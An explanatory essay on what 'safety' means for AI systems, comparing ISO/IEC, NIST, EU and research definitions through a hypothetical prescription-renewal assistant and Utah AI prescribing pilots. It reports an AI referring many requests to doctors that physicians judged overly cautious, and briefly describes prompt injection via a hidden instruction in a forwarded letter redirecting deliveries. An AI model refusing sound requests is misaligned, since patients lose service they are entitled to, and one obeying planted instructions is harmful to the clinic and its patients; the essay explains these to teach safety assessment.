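# What it means for an AI system to be safe: reliability, robustness, privacy, security and protection from harm

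## The components of safety and what each term means

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from doing harm, but engineers, standards bodies, governments and researchers disagree about what "safety" covers. For example, a chatbot that leaks its users' messages without endangering anyone's life, health or property is safe under the definition that the international standards bodies published in 2022, but unsafe under any definition that treats loss of privacy as a harm.

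It is hard to tell which parts of this disagreement are about what matters and which are only about words until the terms are defined. In the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, Casper and Mindermann (2026) warn that authors in the field use "non-equivalent definitions" and that the glossary defines terms only as the agenda uses them.

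### Model and system

An AI model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is one or more models as people use them, together with the interfaces, filters, tools and data around them. Casper and Mindermann compare the model to an engine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review backed by national governments of the evidence on general-purpose AI, gives the example of a general-purpose language model that becomes a chatbot when a developer adds content filters and a user interface.

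A clinic might let an AI assistant renew prescriptions. Patients with long-term conditions write to it when their tablets run low, and a language model reads their messages. The clinic's engineers have connected the model to patient records, a table of standard doses and the pharmacy, where a pharmacist checks each prescription before handing out the tablets. They have also added a rule that sends unusual requests to a doctor. Deleting that rule would change the system without changing the model.

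### From hazard to harm to risk

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards for use worldwide. Their guide for the people who draft those standards, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Wider definitions add damage to rights and institutions. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so it can exist before any harm occurs. If someone at the clinic types 10 mg into the dose table where the published guideline gives 5 mg, the hazard exists from that moment.

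ISO/IEC place two steps between the hazard and the harm. A hazardous situation arises when the hazard can reach someone, here a patient who takes that drug. A hazardous event is one that can cause the harm, here the assistant issuing a prescription for 10 mg. The harm occurs when the patient takes the tablets and faints. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard more broadly, as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, so issuing the prescription would itself be a hazard under their definition. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, gives the example of a program in a car that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. The misreading is also a hazard but not yet a harm, since the driver may brake anyway.

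Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability has three ingredients in the ISO/IEC guide: exposure to the hazardous situation, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. One can write them as a product:

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(event, given exposure) × P(nobody averts the harm, given the event)

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 renewals a month, and 2% of them, or 200, are for the drug with the wrong entry. It consults the dose table only when a patient's last prescription has lapsed, which happens in 5% of cases, so it writes 10 wrong prescriptions. The pharmacist catches nine of them. If everyone who takes the wrong dose faints, the clinic can expect one patient to faint each month, a probability of 1 in 10,000 per renewal. If a busier pharmacist caught only half of the errors, that would rise to five patients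 a month.

Risk also depends on the severity of the harm. A 1 in 10,000 chance that a patient bleeds internally is a much larger risk than the same chance that the patient faints. Habli gives the usual technical formula, in which risk is likelihood multiplied by severity, whereas ISO/IEC refer only to a "combination" of the two. Multiplication makes a thousand harms of severity 1 equal to one harm of severity 1,000, so anyone who rejects that equivalence needs another way to combine likelihood and severity. Calculating a risk does not determine whether it is acceptable.

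### The seven terms

The most convenient starting point for defining the components of safety is ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), also known as TS 5723. It is a vocabulary for information technology in general, and ISO and IEC took most of its entries from their older standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) quotes its definitions of accuracy, reliability, robustness and safety directly in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's framework for managing AI risk. NIST adapted the definition of resilience and used its own wording for security and privacy. The framework is now under revision. ISO/IEC and NIST both treat safety as one of several desirable properties under the heading of trustworthiness.

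| Term | ISO/IEC vocabulary | NIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | closeness of results to "the true values or the values accepted as being true" | the same |
| Reliability | an item's ability "to perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions | the same |
| Robustness | a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances" | the same |
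| Resilience | a system's capability to keep its functions and structure through internal and external change, and to "degrade gracefully when this is necessary" | adds withstanding unexpected adverse events, and degrading safely as well as gracefully |
| Safety | under defined conditions, the system does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment | the same |
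| Security | resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts "designed to cause harm or damage to a system" | maintaining confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use |
| Privacy | "freedom from intrusion into the private life or affairs of an individual" | norms and practices that help to safeguard autonomy, identity and dignity |

People most often confuse accuracy with reliability. Accuracy is how close results are to the truth. Reliability is performing as required over a period of time, so it depends on what is required. A clock that runs five minutes fast all year is inaccurate, but it is perfectly reliable if its owner only needs an alarm once every 24 hours. If the owner needs the correct time, the clock is neither accurate nor reliable. ISO/IEC also define reliability in a second sense, taken from cybersecurity, as consistency of intended behaviour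 and results. Bengio and colleagues similarly define it as consistently performing the intended function under the conditions the system was designed for. In everyday talk about AI, "unreliable" usually means inconsistent.

The two also need different measurements. For accuracy, NIST recommends measures such as false positive and false negative rates, on test cases that represent the expected use. A single overall percentage can hide a high error rate in a small group of cases. Suppose the assistant should approve 950 of 1,000 test requests and send the other 50 to a doctor. It approves 945 of the 950, but also wrongly approves 10 of the 50. It has then made 985 correct decisions, or 98.5%, but one in five of the patients who needed a doctor did not get one.

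Reliability also needs a unit of time or use. ISO/IEC mention calendar time, operating cycles and distance run, and the natural unit for the assistant is the renewal. If it handles each renewal as required with probability 0.98, and one failure does not make another more likely, the probability that a patient who renews every month goes a year without a failure is 0.98 to the twelfth power, or about 0.78.

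A robust system maintains its performance when conditions change, while a resilient system can keep working after a failure, even if less well. A tyre that grips as well on wet roads as on dry ones is robust, and a run-flat tyre is resilient because the driver can still reach a garage at reduced speed after a puncture. ISO/IEC took their definition of robustness from an earlier standard on AI terminology, but replaced "any" circumstances with "a variety of" circumstances. The new condition is far easier to meet, and it obliges anyone who claims robustness to specify the circumstances. Adversarial robustness is robustness to inputs that someone has chosen in order to make the system fail.

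Bengio and colleagues define both robustness and resilience differently. In their glossary, robustness means behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including when malicious users deliberately try to make the system act harmfully. An assistant that refuses every unfamiliar request could be robust in that sense, but not under the ISO/IEC definition, because its performance has collapsed. They define resilience as the ability of societal systems to absorb shocks, adapt to them and recover. A call for "more resilience" may therefore concern a piece of software or a country's hospitals, depending on who makes it.

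Security concerns the protection of a system, while privacy concerns a person. The three nouns in NIST's wording are standard in computer security. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data, integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means that people with permission can get it when they need it. A hospital can violate its patients' privacy without a security breach if it sells their records to an insurer over an encrypted line, under a contract it was free to sign. An attacker who floods the hospital's servers until they stop breaches its security but leaves privacy intact, because the attacker learns nothing about anyone.

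NIST lists several common security concerns for AI, including adversarial examples (inputs altered to produce errors), the poisoning of training data, and the theft of models or data through the system's interfaces. Habli separates security from safety by intent, calling unintended harm a safety accident or incident and malicious harm a security event.

In its vocabulary, ISO/IEC broadened an older definition of privacy by cutting a clause that limited it to intrusions from "undue or illegal gathering and use of data". NIST adds that a system may infer private facts that nobody gave it, which matters especially for AI. Bengio and colleagues define privacy as a person's right to control how others access or process data about them.

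The 2022 definition of safety covers only danger to life, health, property and the environment. A system fails it by leading to a state of danger, so a near miss counts even if nobody gets hurt. The definition applies "under defined conditions", which have to be specified for each system. It does not mention probability, although the same two bodies had defined safety as freedom from intolerable risk in their 2014 guide. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching a dangerous state would fail the 2022 definition, if read strictly, but would pass the 2014 one in most settings. Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction, which takes account of probability and explicitly includes attackers.

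### One fault at a time

The clinic's written requirements are that its assistant apply the clinic's dose table, treat identical requests the same way and answer within a minute. Each fault below affects only one of the components other than safety. Definitions of safety differ on whether a given fault makes the assistant unsafe.

If a typing error in a clinic's dosing table lists 10 mg instead of the guideline's 5 mg, an assistant that prescribes 10 mg is inaccurate by the guideline. It is still reliable, because it applied the table as the clinic required and will keep doing so. If the clinic had also required it to "always prescribe the correct dose", the error would count against its reliability too. Disagreements about whether a system is reliable are therefore often disagreements about its specification.

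With the table corrected, a patient asks for more tablets and the assistant prescribes a month's supply. The engineers replay the same message against the same record, and the assistant prescribes three months' supply. The guideline allows both, so both answers are accurate. But the clinic required the assistant to treat identical requests the same way, so the assistant is unreliable. Language models are prone to this inconsistency because they usually pick each word partly by chance.

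A robustness fault appears when patients word their requests in ways the engineers didn't expect. The clinic's assistant always handles "Please renew my blood pressure tablets" correctly, but it answers "Nearly out of the little white ones for my pressure" by saying that no such medicine exists. Nobody is attacking the assistant, and it still performs as required on the wording the clinic specified it for. Testers can measure the fault by writing each request in several ways and comparing the results, which might be 98% correct on the standard wording and 81% on the paraphrases. If a patient who wanted extra sedatives looked for a phrasing that got past the rule about unusual requests, the same kind of test would measure adversarial robustness.

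Then the patient database goes down for five minutes. No assistant can renew a prescription without the record, but a resilient one would queue the requests, tell patients about the delay, and process them once the database came back. This one freezes until an engineer restarts it two days later, and by then the queued requests are lost. The useful measures are recovery time and the share of requests that survive the fault, because accuracy on the requests it did answer would not show this failure.

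Suppose a patient forwards a letter from a supplier in which somebody has hidden an instruction to send all further deliveries to a different address, and the assistant follows it. This is prompt injection, an attack that works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is supposed to read as one stream of text, and may mistake one for the other. The prescription is still correct and the attacker has read nobody's records, but the clinic's data has been altered without permission, which is a security fault. A 3% failure rate is more serious here than in an accuracy score because an attacker can keep trying. If the assistant follows 3% of planted instructions, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 95%.

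Privacy can fail without an attacker. Suppose a man with HIV shares a phone with his brother, and a clinic's AI assistant texts the number in his record: "Your antiretroviral tablets are ready." The dose is right, the message went to the number the clinic intended, and the illness isn't mentioned, but the brother looks up "antiretroviral" and learns the diagnosis.

Suppose, finally, that the engineers fix all of these problems. The doses match the guideline, the same request gets the same answer however a patient phrases it, the assistant recovers from database faults and ignores planted instructions, and its reminders mention no medicine. A woman of 70 renews her blood-pressure tablets by message for two years and always gets the right tablets at the right dose. Before the clinic had the assistant, she collected each renewal in person and a nurse took her pulse, but now nobody takes it.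 In the second year her heartbeat becomes irregular, which she does not feel, and she has a stroke. A pulse check would probably have found the irregular heartbeat.

Casper and Mindermann use two terms from systems engineering that fit her case. Verification means checking whether the engineers built the system right, and validation means checking whether they built the right system. The assistant passes verification because it does everything in its specification. The people who wrote that specification thought of a renewal visit as a way of handing out tablets, and only validation could have shown them what else the visit did. Whether the assistant counts as safe under the 2022 ISO/IEC definition depends on how the clinic wrote the "defined conditions". If the clinic specified that every patient sees a nurse twice a year, her case falls outside those conditions and the assistant still counts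 as safe. If the clinic didn't mention visits, one can argue that the assistant led to a state that endangered her health.

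## Safety as freedom from unacceptable risk

Engineers who work on aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices call a system safe if its remaining risk is acceptable, because they do not expect to remove every risk. The American scientist William Lowrance gave the classic statement of this idea in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which separates measuring risk from judging safety. Scientists and engineers can measure or estimate a risk, but whether it is acceptable, and therefore whether the system is safe, is a judgement for the public or its representatives. For example, a toxicologist might establish that a food dye causes one extra cancer in every million people who eat it, but further experiments could not determine whether that risk is acceptable.

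The standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted the same idea, defining safety in 1986 as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Their current guide uses "tolerable" instead of "acceptable", and SFRP (2022), the French radiation protection society, notes in its slides on the guide that the two words are synonyms there. Electropedia's *tolerable risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, defines a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". The same car without seat belts could therefore count as safe in 1950 and unsafe today.

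The engineers' definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk lets people compare a risky option with a less risky one, and with the risk of having neither. Definitions that leave out acceptability are hard to use. If a safe system is one that cannot cause harm, no staircase, aspirin or aeroplane is safe, and the word no longer helps anyone choose between them. Defining safety as having caused no harm so far would make every new product safe until it causes harm. The engineers' definition also has decades of practice behind it. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) points out that it underlies IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics and software, and that companies often use compliance with such standards as evidence that they have met their legal duties.

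### Habli's definition, term by term

Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, extends the 1986 wording to define AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI".

The word "use" ties safety to a context, so safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings. For Habli, the context includes other software, physical conditions, the people who work with the AI and the institution that bought it. A hospital that installs a triage program to make up for missing nurses puts it in a different context from one that gives the same program to a full team. The training data is a context too, because a model carries the biases in its data wherever people use it.

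"Caused" covers direct causes, such as a neural network that steers a car, and indirect ones, such as a program that advises a doctor who then decides. The cause may also arise long before the system is used. In Habli's example, a language model recommends an unsafe medicine because its training data included promotional material. Engineers have to reason forwards from a design to the accidents it might produce, and backwards from an accident to its origin. Both are difficult when nobody can explain how the model arrived at its output.

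Habli uses "harm" in the engineers' usual sense, with damage to mental health included. He also keeps the usual formula for risk, but denies that risk is "an objective truth to be discovered and calculated". A risk estimate depends on things analysts can only guess at, such as how people will use a tool, so two competent analysts can reach different estimates for the same system.

The word "unacceptable" leaves open the question of "acceptable risk to whom and given what else", as Habli puts it. Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to help answer it. "Freedom" from such risk is rarely certain, so anyone who claims it should also state how confident they are. That confidence depends on how well the protective measures work and how much is still unknown about the AI and its surroundings.

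Habli pairs this definition with a second one that replaces "freedom from" with "protection from". Freedom from unacceptable risk is a condition, while protection is what people and machines do to create that condition and maintain it as circumstances change. If the pharmacist who catches nine of every ten wrong prescriptions leaves and nobody takes over the checks, the clinic may go for months without an accident, but it has lost that protection. An inspector who only counted accidents would miss the loss, so engineers inspect the protections as well.

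### Two serious harms in a million renewals

Suppose a national service uses AI to renew a million prescriptions a year. It gives a wrong dose in 1 of every 10,000 renewals, and 1 in 50 wrong doses causes serious harm, such as internal bleeding:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/50 = 2 serious harms a year

Two harms a year is an average. If one harm does not make another more likely, the service has about a 14% chance of a year with no harms and a 5% chance of a year with five or more. A single year without harm is therefore weak evidence that the service has improved.

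Engineers can work on likelihood and severity separately. For example, they might switch to a cheaper model that gets 200 doses wrong a year, twice as many as before, but add a firm upper limit on every dose so that only 1 wrong dose in 400 does serious harm. Despite the extra errors, the service would carry less risk of serious harm, with one case expected every two years.

### Who decides whether two is acceptable

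British safety law requires risk in such cases to be as low as reasonably practicable. *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, established the test that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive added rough limits. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as normally intolerable for members of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, people who create a risk must keep reducing it as far as reasonably practicable.

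A patient who renews every month with the national service runs a yearly risk of serious harm of 24 in a million, or about 1 in 42,000. Even if every serious harm were a death, that risk would fall in the middle band. Suppose a second check on each dose costs 20p, or £200,000 a year, and prevents one of the two harms. If society values avoiding that harm at £150,000, the check costs more than its benefit, but not grossly more, so the service should pay for it. The service would not have to pay for a check that cost £10 a renewal, or £10 million a year, because that would be grossly disproportionate to the same benefit. The law sets no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

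A second principle is that a new system should be no worse than present practice. If doctors who renew prescriptions by hand give a wrong dose in 1 of 5,000 cases, and their errors are as harmful as the AI service's, they cause four serious harms per million renewals, twice as many as the service. Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"* describes a broader comparison, which the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed in 1969. Starr compared the risk from an industrial activity with the risks people already run in everyday life, and separated voluntary risks, such as rock climbing, from involuntary ones.

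Habli is wary of using doctors' past performance as the main benchmark, because it may not fit new or unforeseen situations. The comparison also depends on what counts as part of the old practice. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, often finds at a six-month visit that a patient's medical history or situation has changed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Comparing only wrong doses would leave out the changes doctors discover at these visits.

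An average can also hide an unfair distribution of risk. Suppose a tenth of the patients have weak kidneys and need lower doses, and both serious harms each year happen to them. Their risk is 20 per million renewals, ten times the average, and everyone else's is zero, though all the patients enjoy the convenience. In Habli's model of an ethical argument for an AI system, the main claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, similarly argued that people should judge a risk together with the technology's benefits and consider the views of everyone exposed to it.

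The service could be better than doctors overall and still be unfair to patients with weak kidneys, so someone has to choose between the principles. In Europe, companies may make much of that choice. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard supporting the EU's AI Act, would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't specify acceptable levels.

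In January 2026, Utah let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew about 190 medicines. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived those requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter that asked the state to suspend the programme and complained that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The next day, the state's licensing division and AI office (DOPL and OAIP, 2026) declined to suspend the programme, but kept the power to cancel it if the company missed its safety benchmarks.

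Lowrance's division of labour does not settle that dispute. The doctors on the board know what goes wrong in renewals, which helps them estimate the risk, while the state government represents the public that has to accept it. Patients choose whether to use the service, so the risk is voluntary in Starr's sense, but they need some idea of its size to make an informed choice.

### Target failure rates

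In some industries, engineers agree on acceptable failure rates before building anything. IEC 61508 has four "safety integrity levels" for safety functions, which are automatic actions that keep equipment out of danger, such as opening a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high.

| Level | Function needed at most once a year: chance that it fails when needed | Function in frequent or constant use: chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
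| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers choose the level by working backwards from the risk they will tolerate. If the pressure becomes dangerous once every five years, and they will tolerate one burst tank in 10,000 years, the valve may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which puts it at level 3.

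Civil aviation regulators in the United States and Europe set a target that each failure that would probably destroy an airliner should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. They derived the figure from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of these caused by faults in the aircraft's systems. A new design that was no worse would have one such accident in 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind, so they divided that rate by 100 to get one in a billion for each. The target was therefore based on doing no worse than present practice, and it relied on a convenient guess about the number of possible failures.

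### How much testing a low rate takes

A target is only useful if someone can tell whether a system meets it. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

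For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The true rate may be far below 3/*n*, but testers cannot establish that from the clean record alone.

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which AI prescribes topical acne treatments. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the pilot will last a year and that patients with severe or complex acne will go to a human doctor. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes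 directly and a physician reviews each case afterwards. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, written approval from the state and no serious adverse events.

If physicians review 500 cases and find no serious error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%, on the serious error rate. That would be 6,000 serious errors among a million patients. A service that made a serious error in 1 of every 500 cases would have a 37% chance of getting through the 500 without one. The pilot can catch gross faults, but most of the reason to expect safety comes from what doctors already know about acne creams. The company told the public that it began with acne because the treatment is "well understood, low risk".

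The evidence on Doctronic's renewals is similarly thin. Nonalgorithmic reports 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. It cites company data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the broadcaster KUER published. The company reports no adverse events, but with fewer than 600 completed renewals, the upper bound on the adverse event rate is still above 0.5%, or 5,000 per million. Among the renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns and both reviewers disagreed with the AI. These disagreements do not show that patients were harmed, though the AI's decisions in those cases may lead to harm.

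Doctronic's best-known figure is 97% agreement with doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. A second physician reviewed the rest, and the company counted a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it. Because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had doubted, this procedure could raise the score but not lower it.

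The physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent blood test, the reviewers might not have known about it either, and their agreement would not show that the AI had missed it. The AI referred 28% of requests to a doctor, and according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, physicians considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. The state's AI office called such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

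By the rule of three, the national service would need 1.5 million renewals in a row without a serious harm to show, by counting harms alone, that it causes no more than two per million. That is every renewal it handles in 18 months. If its true rate were exactly two per million, it would have only a 5% chance of achieving this. For an even chance, its true rate would have to be less than a quarter of that limit.

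Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, which would take 100 cars about 12 and a half years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Injuries are roughly 70 times as common as deaths, so fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would support the matching claim about injuries. The aviation target can't be tested directly, because that would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 300 years with 1,000 aircraft in the air all the time.

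These calculations are all valid only if the trials are independent and resemble later use. One wrong entry in a dose table affects everyone who takes that drug, so errors can occur in clusters. And 500 cases without an error provide no evidence about a drug that none of those patients took.

### Safety cases

Because direct testing takes so long, engineers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They start with one main claim, break it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attach evidence to each.

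The main claim for the national service might be that adults who renew medicines on an approved list suffer at most two serious harms per million renewals. Engineers could split this into two claims, one about how often doses are wrong and one about how often wrong doses do serious harm. For the first, suppose pharmacists recheck 100,000 renewals and find four wrong doses. Extending the reasoning behind the rule of three to four failures gives an upper bound of about 9.2/100,000, or 92 wrong doses per million renewals. For the second, suppose hospital records show that at most 1 in 50 past dosing errors led to serious harm. Multiplying the two gives about 1.8 serious harms per million renewals, just under the limit. This approach requires 100,000 checked renewals, whereas testing the main claim directly would require 1.5 million renewals with no serious harm.

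The shortcut depends on the extra assumptions that the rechecked renewals resemble later ones, that the pharmacists notice wrong doses, and that the AI's errors are no more harmful than those in the hospital records. The last assumption is doubtful, because a tired doctor might write 10 mg for 5 mg, while a program that loses a decimal point could turn 5.0 mg into 50 mg. If 1 in 5 of the AI's wrong doses did serious harm, the same 100,000 checks would support only a limit of about 18 per million.

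A critic can find that weakness because the engineers have written the assumption down. Habli recommends safety cases largely because they let outsiders question whether the evidence is sufficient, and ask for whom and under what conditions the assumptions hold.

However, the people who write a safety case usually want the product approved. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that preparing the case had become a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

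### AI without a fixed use

The engineers' definition is hardest to apply to general-purpose AI. To estimate a risk, engineers need to know the situations in which people will use a system and roughly how often each will arise. Nobody has this information for a language model that answers medical questions in one conversation and writes software in the next. Habli adds that developers of general-purpose models often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose, and that without one, engineers struggle to write concrete safety requirements or gather evidence before release. A company that builds a service on someone else's model often lacks enough access to the model and its training data to estimate the likelihood of harm.

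Evidence about these models also goes out of date quickly. Suppose the national service relies on a model that its developer updates every two months, and the service handles about 167,000 renewals between updates. Even if none of those renewals causes serious harm, engineers can use the rule of three to show only that the rate of serious harm is below about 18 per million. They can apply that evidence to the next version only if they can argue that the update did not change the relevant behaviour, and that argument is hard to support because the model is opaque.

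Some possible harms have no record of failures. For example, testers cannot run trials until an AI system helps someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. Experts might put the yearly probability of this happening anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. Multiplying by a million deaths gives an expected toll of between one and 1,000 deaths a year, but this range is little more than the experts' guess expressed in deaths.

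Engineers can reply that people always use a general-purpose model for something, and that this use can be assessed. In the draft European standard, an AI system's intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider must also consider misuse that could result from foreseeable human behaviour. A company that advertises a chatbot for health questions has therefore given it a medical purpose, even if it calls the product general-purpose. Regulators can also make risks easier to estimate by narrowing the use, as Utah did when it limited the acne pilot to adults with mild or moderate acne.

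Defenders of the definition can reply that unknown likelihoods don't undermine it, because it already calls for a statement of confidence. If nobody can show that a system's risks are acceptable, it can't be called safe, and the burden of showing this falls on whoever wants to sell it. This defence is convincing, but it gives less help to a regulator deciding which systems to restrict first, because "not shown to be safe" may correctly describe both a homework helper and a system that could help cause an epidemic.

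## Safety as one property in a list, or as the name for the whole list

A health service buying a prescription assistant might ask the supplier to show that the assistant is accurate, robust, secure and safe. The supplier could provide four sets of evidence, or could argue that "safe" just means accurate, robust and secure. Either reply has official backing. NIST and the EU's lawmakers treat safety as separate from accuracy, robustness and security, while many other bodies use "safety", or a phrase that contains it, to cover several of these properties.

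### Safety beside the other properties

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. A valid system demonstrably meets the requirements of a specific intended use, and NIST puts accuracy and robustness under the same heading. Its diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics because NIST considers it necessary for trustworthiness. For example, a program that recommends library books at random harms nobody and leaks no data, but its recommendations are useless.

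NIST gives "safe" its own entry and lists methods for achieving it: simulation, testing in the setting where people will use the system, live monitoring, and the ability to shut the system down or have a person step in. It wants risks of serious injury or death to get the most urgent attention.

An earlier NIST draft, *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), gives a reason for keeping safety separate. It groups the properties by how someone would find out whether a system has them. Accuracy, reliability, robustness and security are "technical" because software can, at least in principle, measure them with little human input. Safety and privacy are "socio-technical" because people have to judge them. NIST's example is drug approval, where experts judge whether a drug is safe by the standards of their field and the expectations of society, and may later revise those standards. This is close to Lowrance's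 division between measuring a risk and judging whether it is acceptable. NIST dropped the grouping in 2023 and now describes all seven characteristics as socio-technical.

The EU's AI Act also separates the properties but handles safety differently. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep it consistent throughout the system's life. The law doesn't define "appropriate" with numbers. High-risk systems are mainly those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, and those that protect people inside products such as lifts.

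In the instructions for use, the provider must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Robustness concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the provider may achieve it with backups or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become input for later decisions. Cybersecurity concerns outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. Its separation from robustness matters for the dispute over whether security is part of safety.

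None of these three duties is called safety. The Act protects "health, safety and fundamental rights" mainly through a separate duty to manage risk. The draft standard for that duty, from CEN-CENELEC, covers damage to property or the environment only where it can affect people's health, safety or rights. The provider of a hiring program might therefore declare an accuracy of 95% and meet Article 15, but still have to address the program's errors because most of the people wrongly rejected are women.

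The Act also uses "safety" in a narrower sense in its rules for high-risk systems. An AI system can be classed as high-risk because it is a "safety component" of a product, and lawmakers found in 2026 that providers could not tell what the term included. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, explains that a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software that stops a lift's doors from closing on someone has a safety function, but software that only shortens the wait for the lift does not, because the regulation excludes efficiency and convenience.

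### Safety as the name for several properties

In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The second, "technical robustness and safety", includes resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. Privacy is in a separate requirement, with data governance.

The group also used some of these words differently from ISO/IEC. It called a system reliable if it works properly with a range of inputs and situations, which is close to what ISO/IEC call robustness. It used "reproducibility" to mean giving the same result under the same conditions. A supplier could therefore show that a system is reliable under one definition without testing what the other requires.

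The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a principle of "robustness, security and safety" in the same year. Under this principle, AI systems should work appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse or other adverse conditions. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted ten principles in 2021, one of which is "safety and security". It covers both unwanted harms, which UNESCO calls safety risks, and vulnerabilities to attack, which it calls security risks.

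It is not obvious whether such phrases name one thing or several. When NIST compared its draft list with the OECD's and the expert group's in 2021, it separated the expert group's "technical robustness", which it listed with the technical properties, from "safety", which it listed with the socio-technical ones. It split the OECD's principle in the same way.

Researchers stretch the word further. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that the computer scientist Rajeev Alur organised for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), found no single concise definition among the participants. It sorted their definitions into three groups:

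- Safety with respect to the system's state means staying within set limits or avoiding bad outcomes. Examples range from a drone that never hits the ceiling to the vague "bad things do not happen".
- Safety with respect to adversaries means withstanding attacks. The participants named robustness and resilience as its key elements.
- Safety with respect to people includes whether they can understand what the system will do and where its limits lie.

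One consequence of the last group, according to some participants, is that a model should count as unsafe if it makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons. If the clinic's assistant prescribes 5 mg because that is the most common number in its training data, and the dose table also gives 5 mg, an accuracy test will not find the fault, but it will show up when a patient needs an unusual dose.

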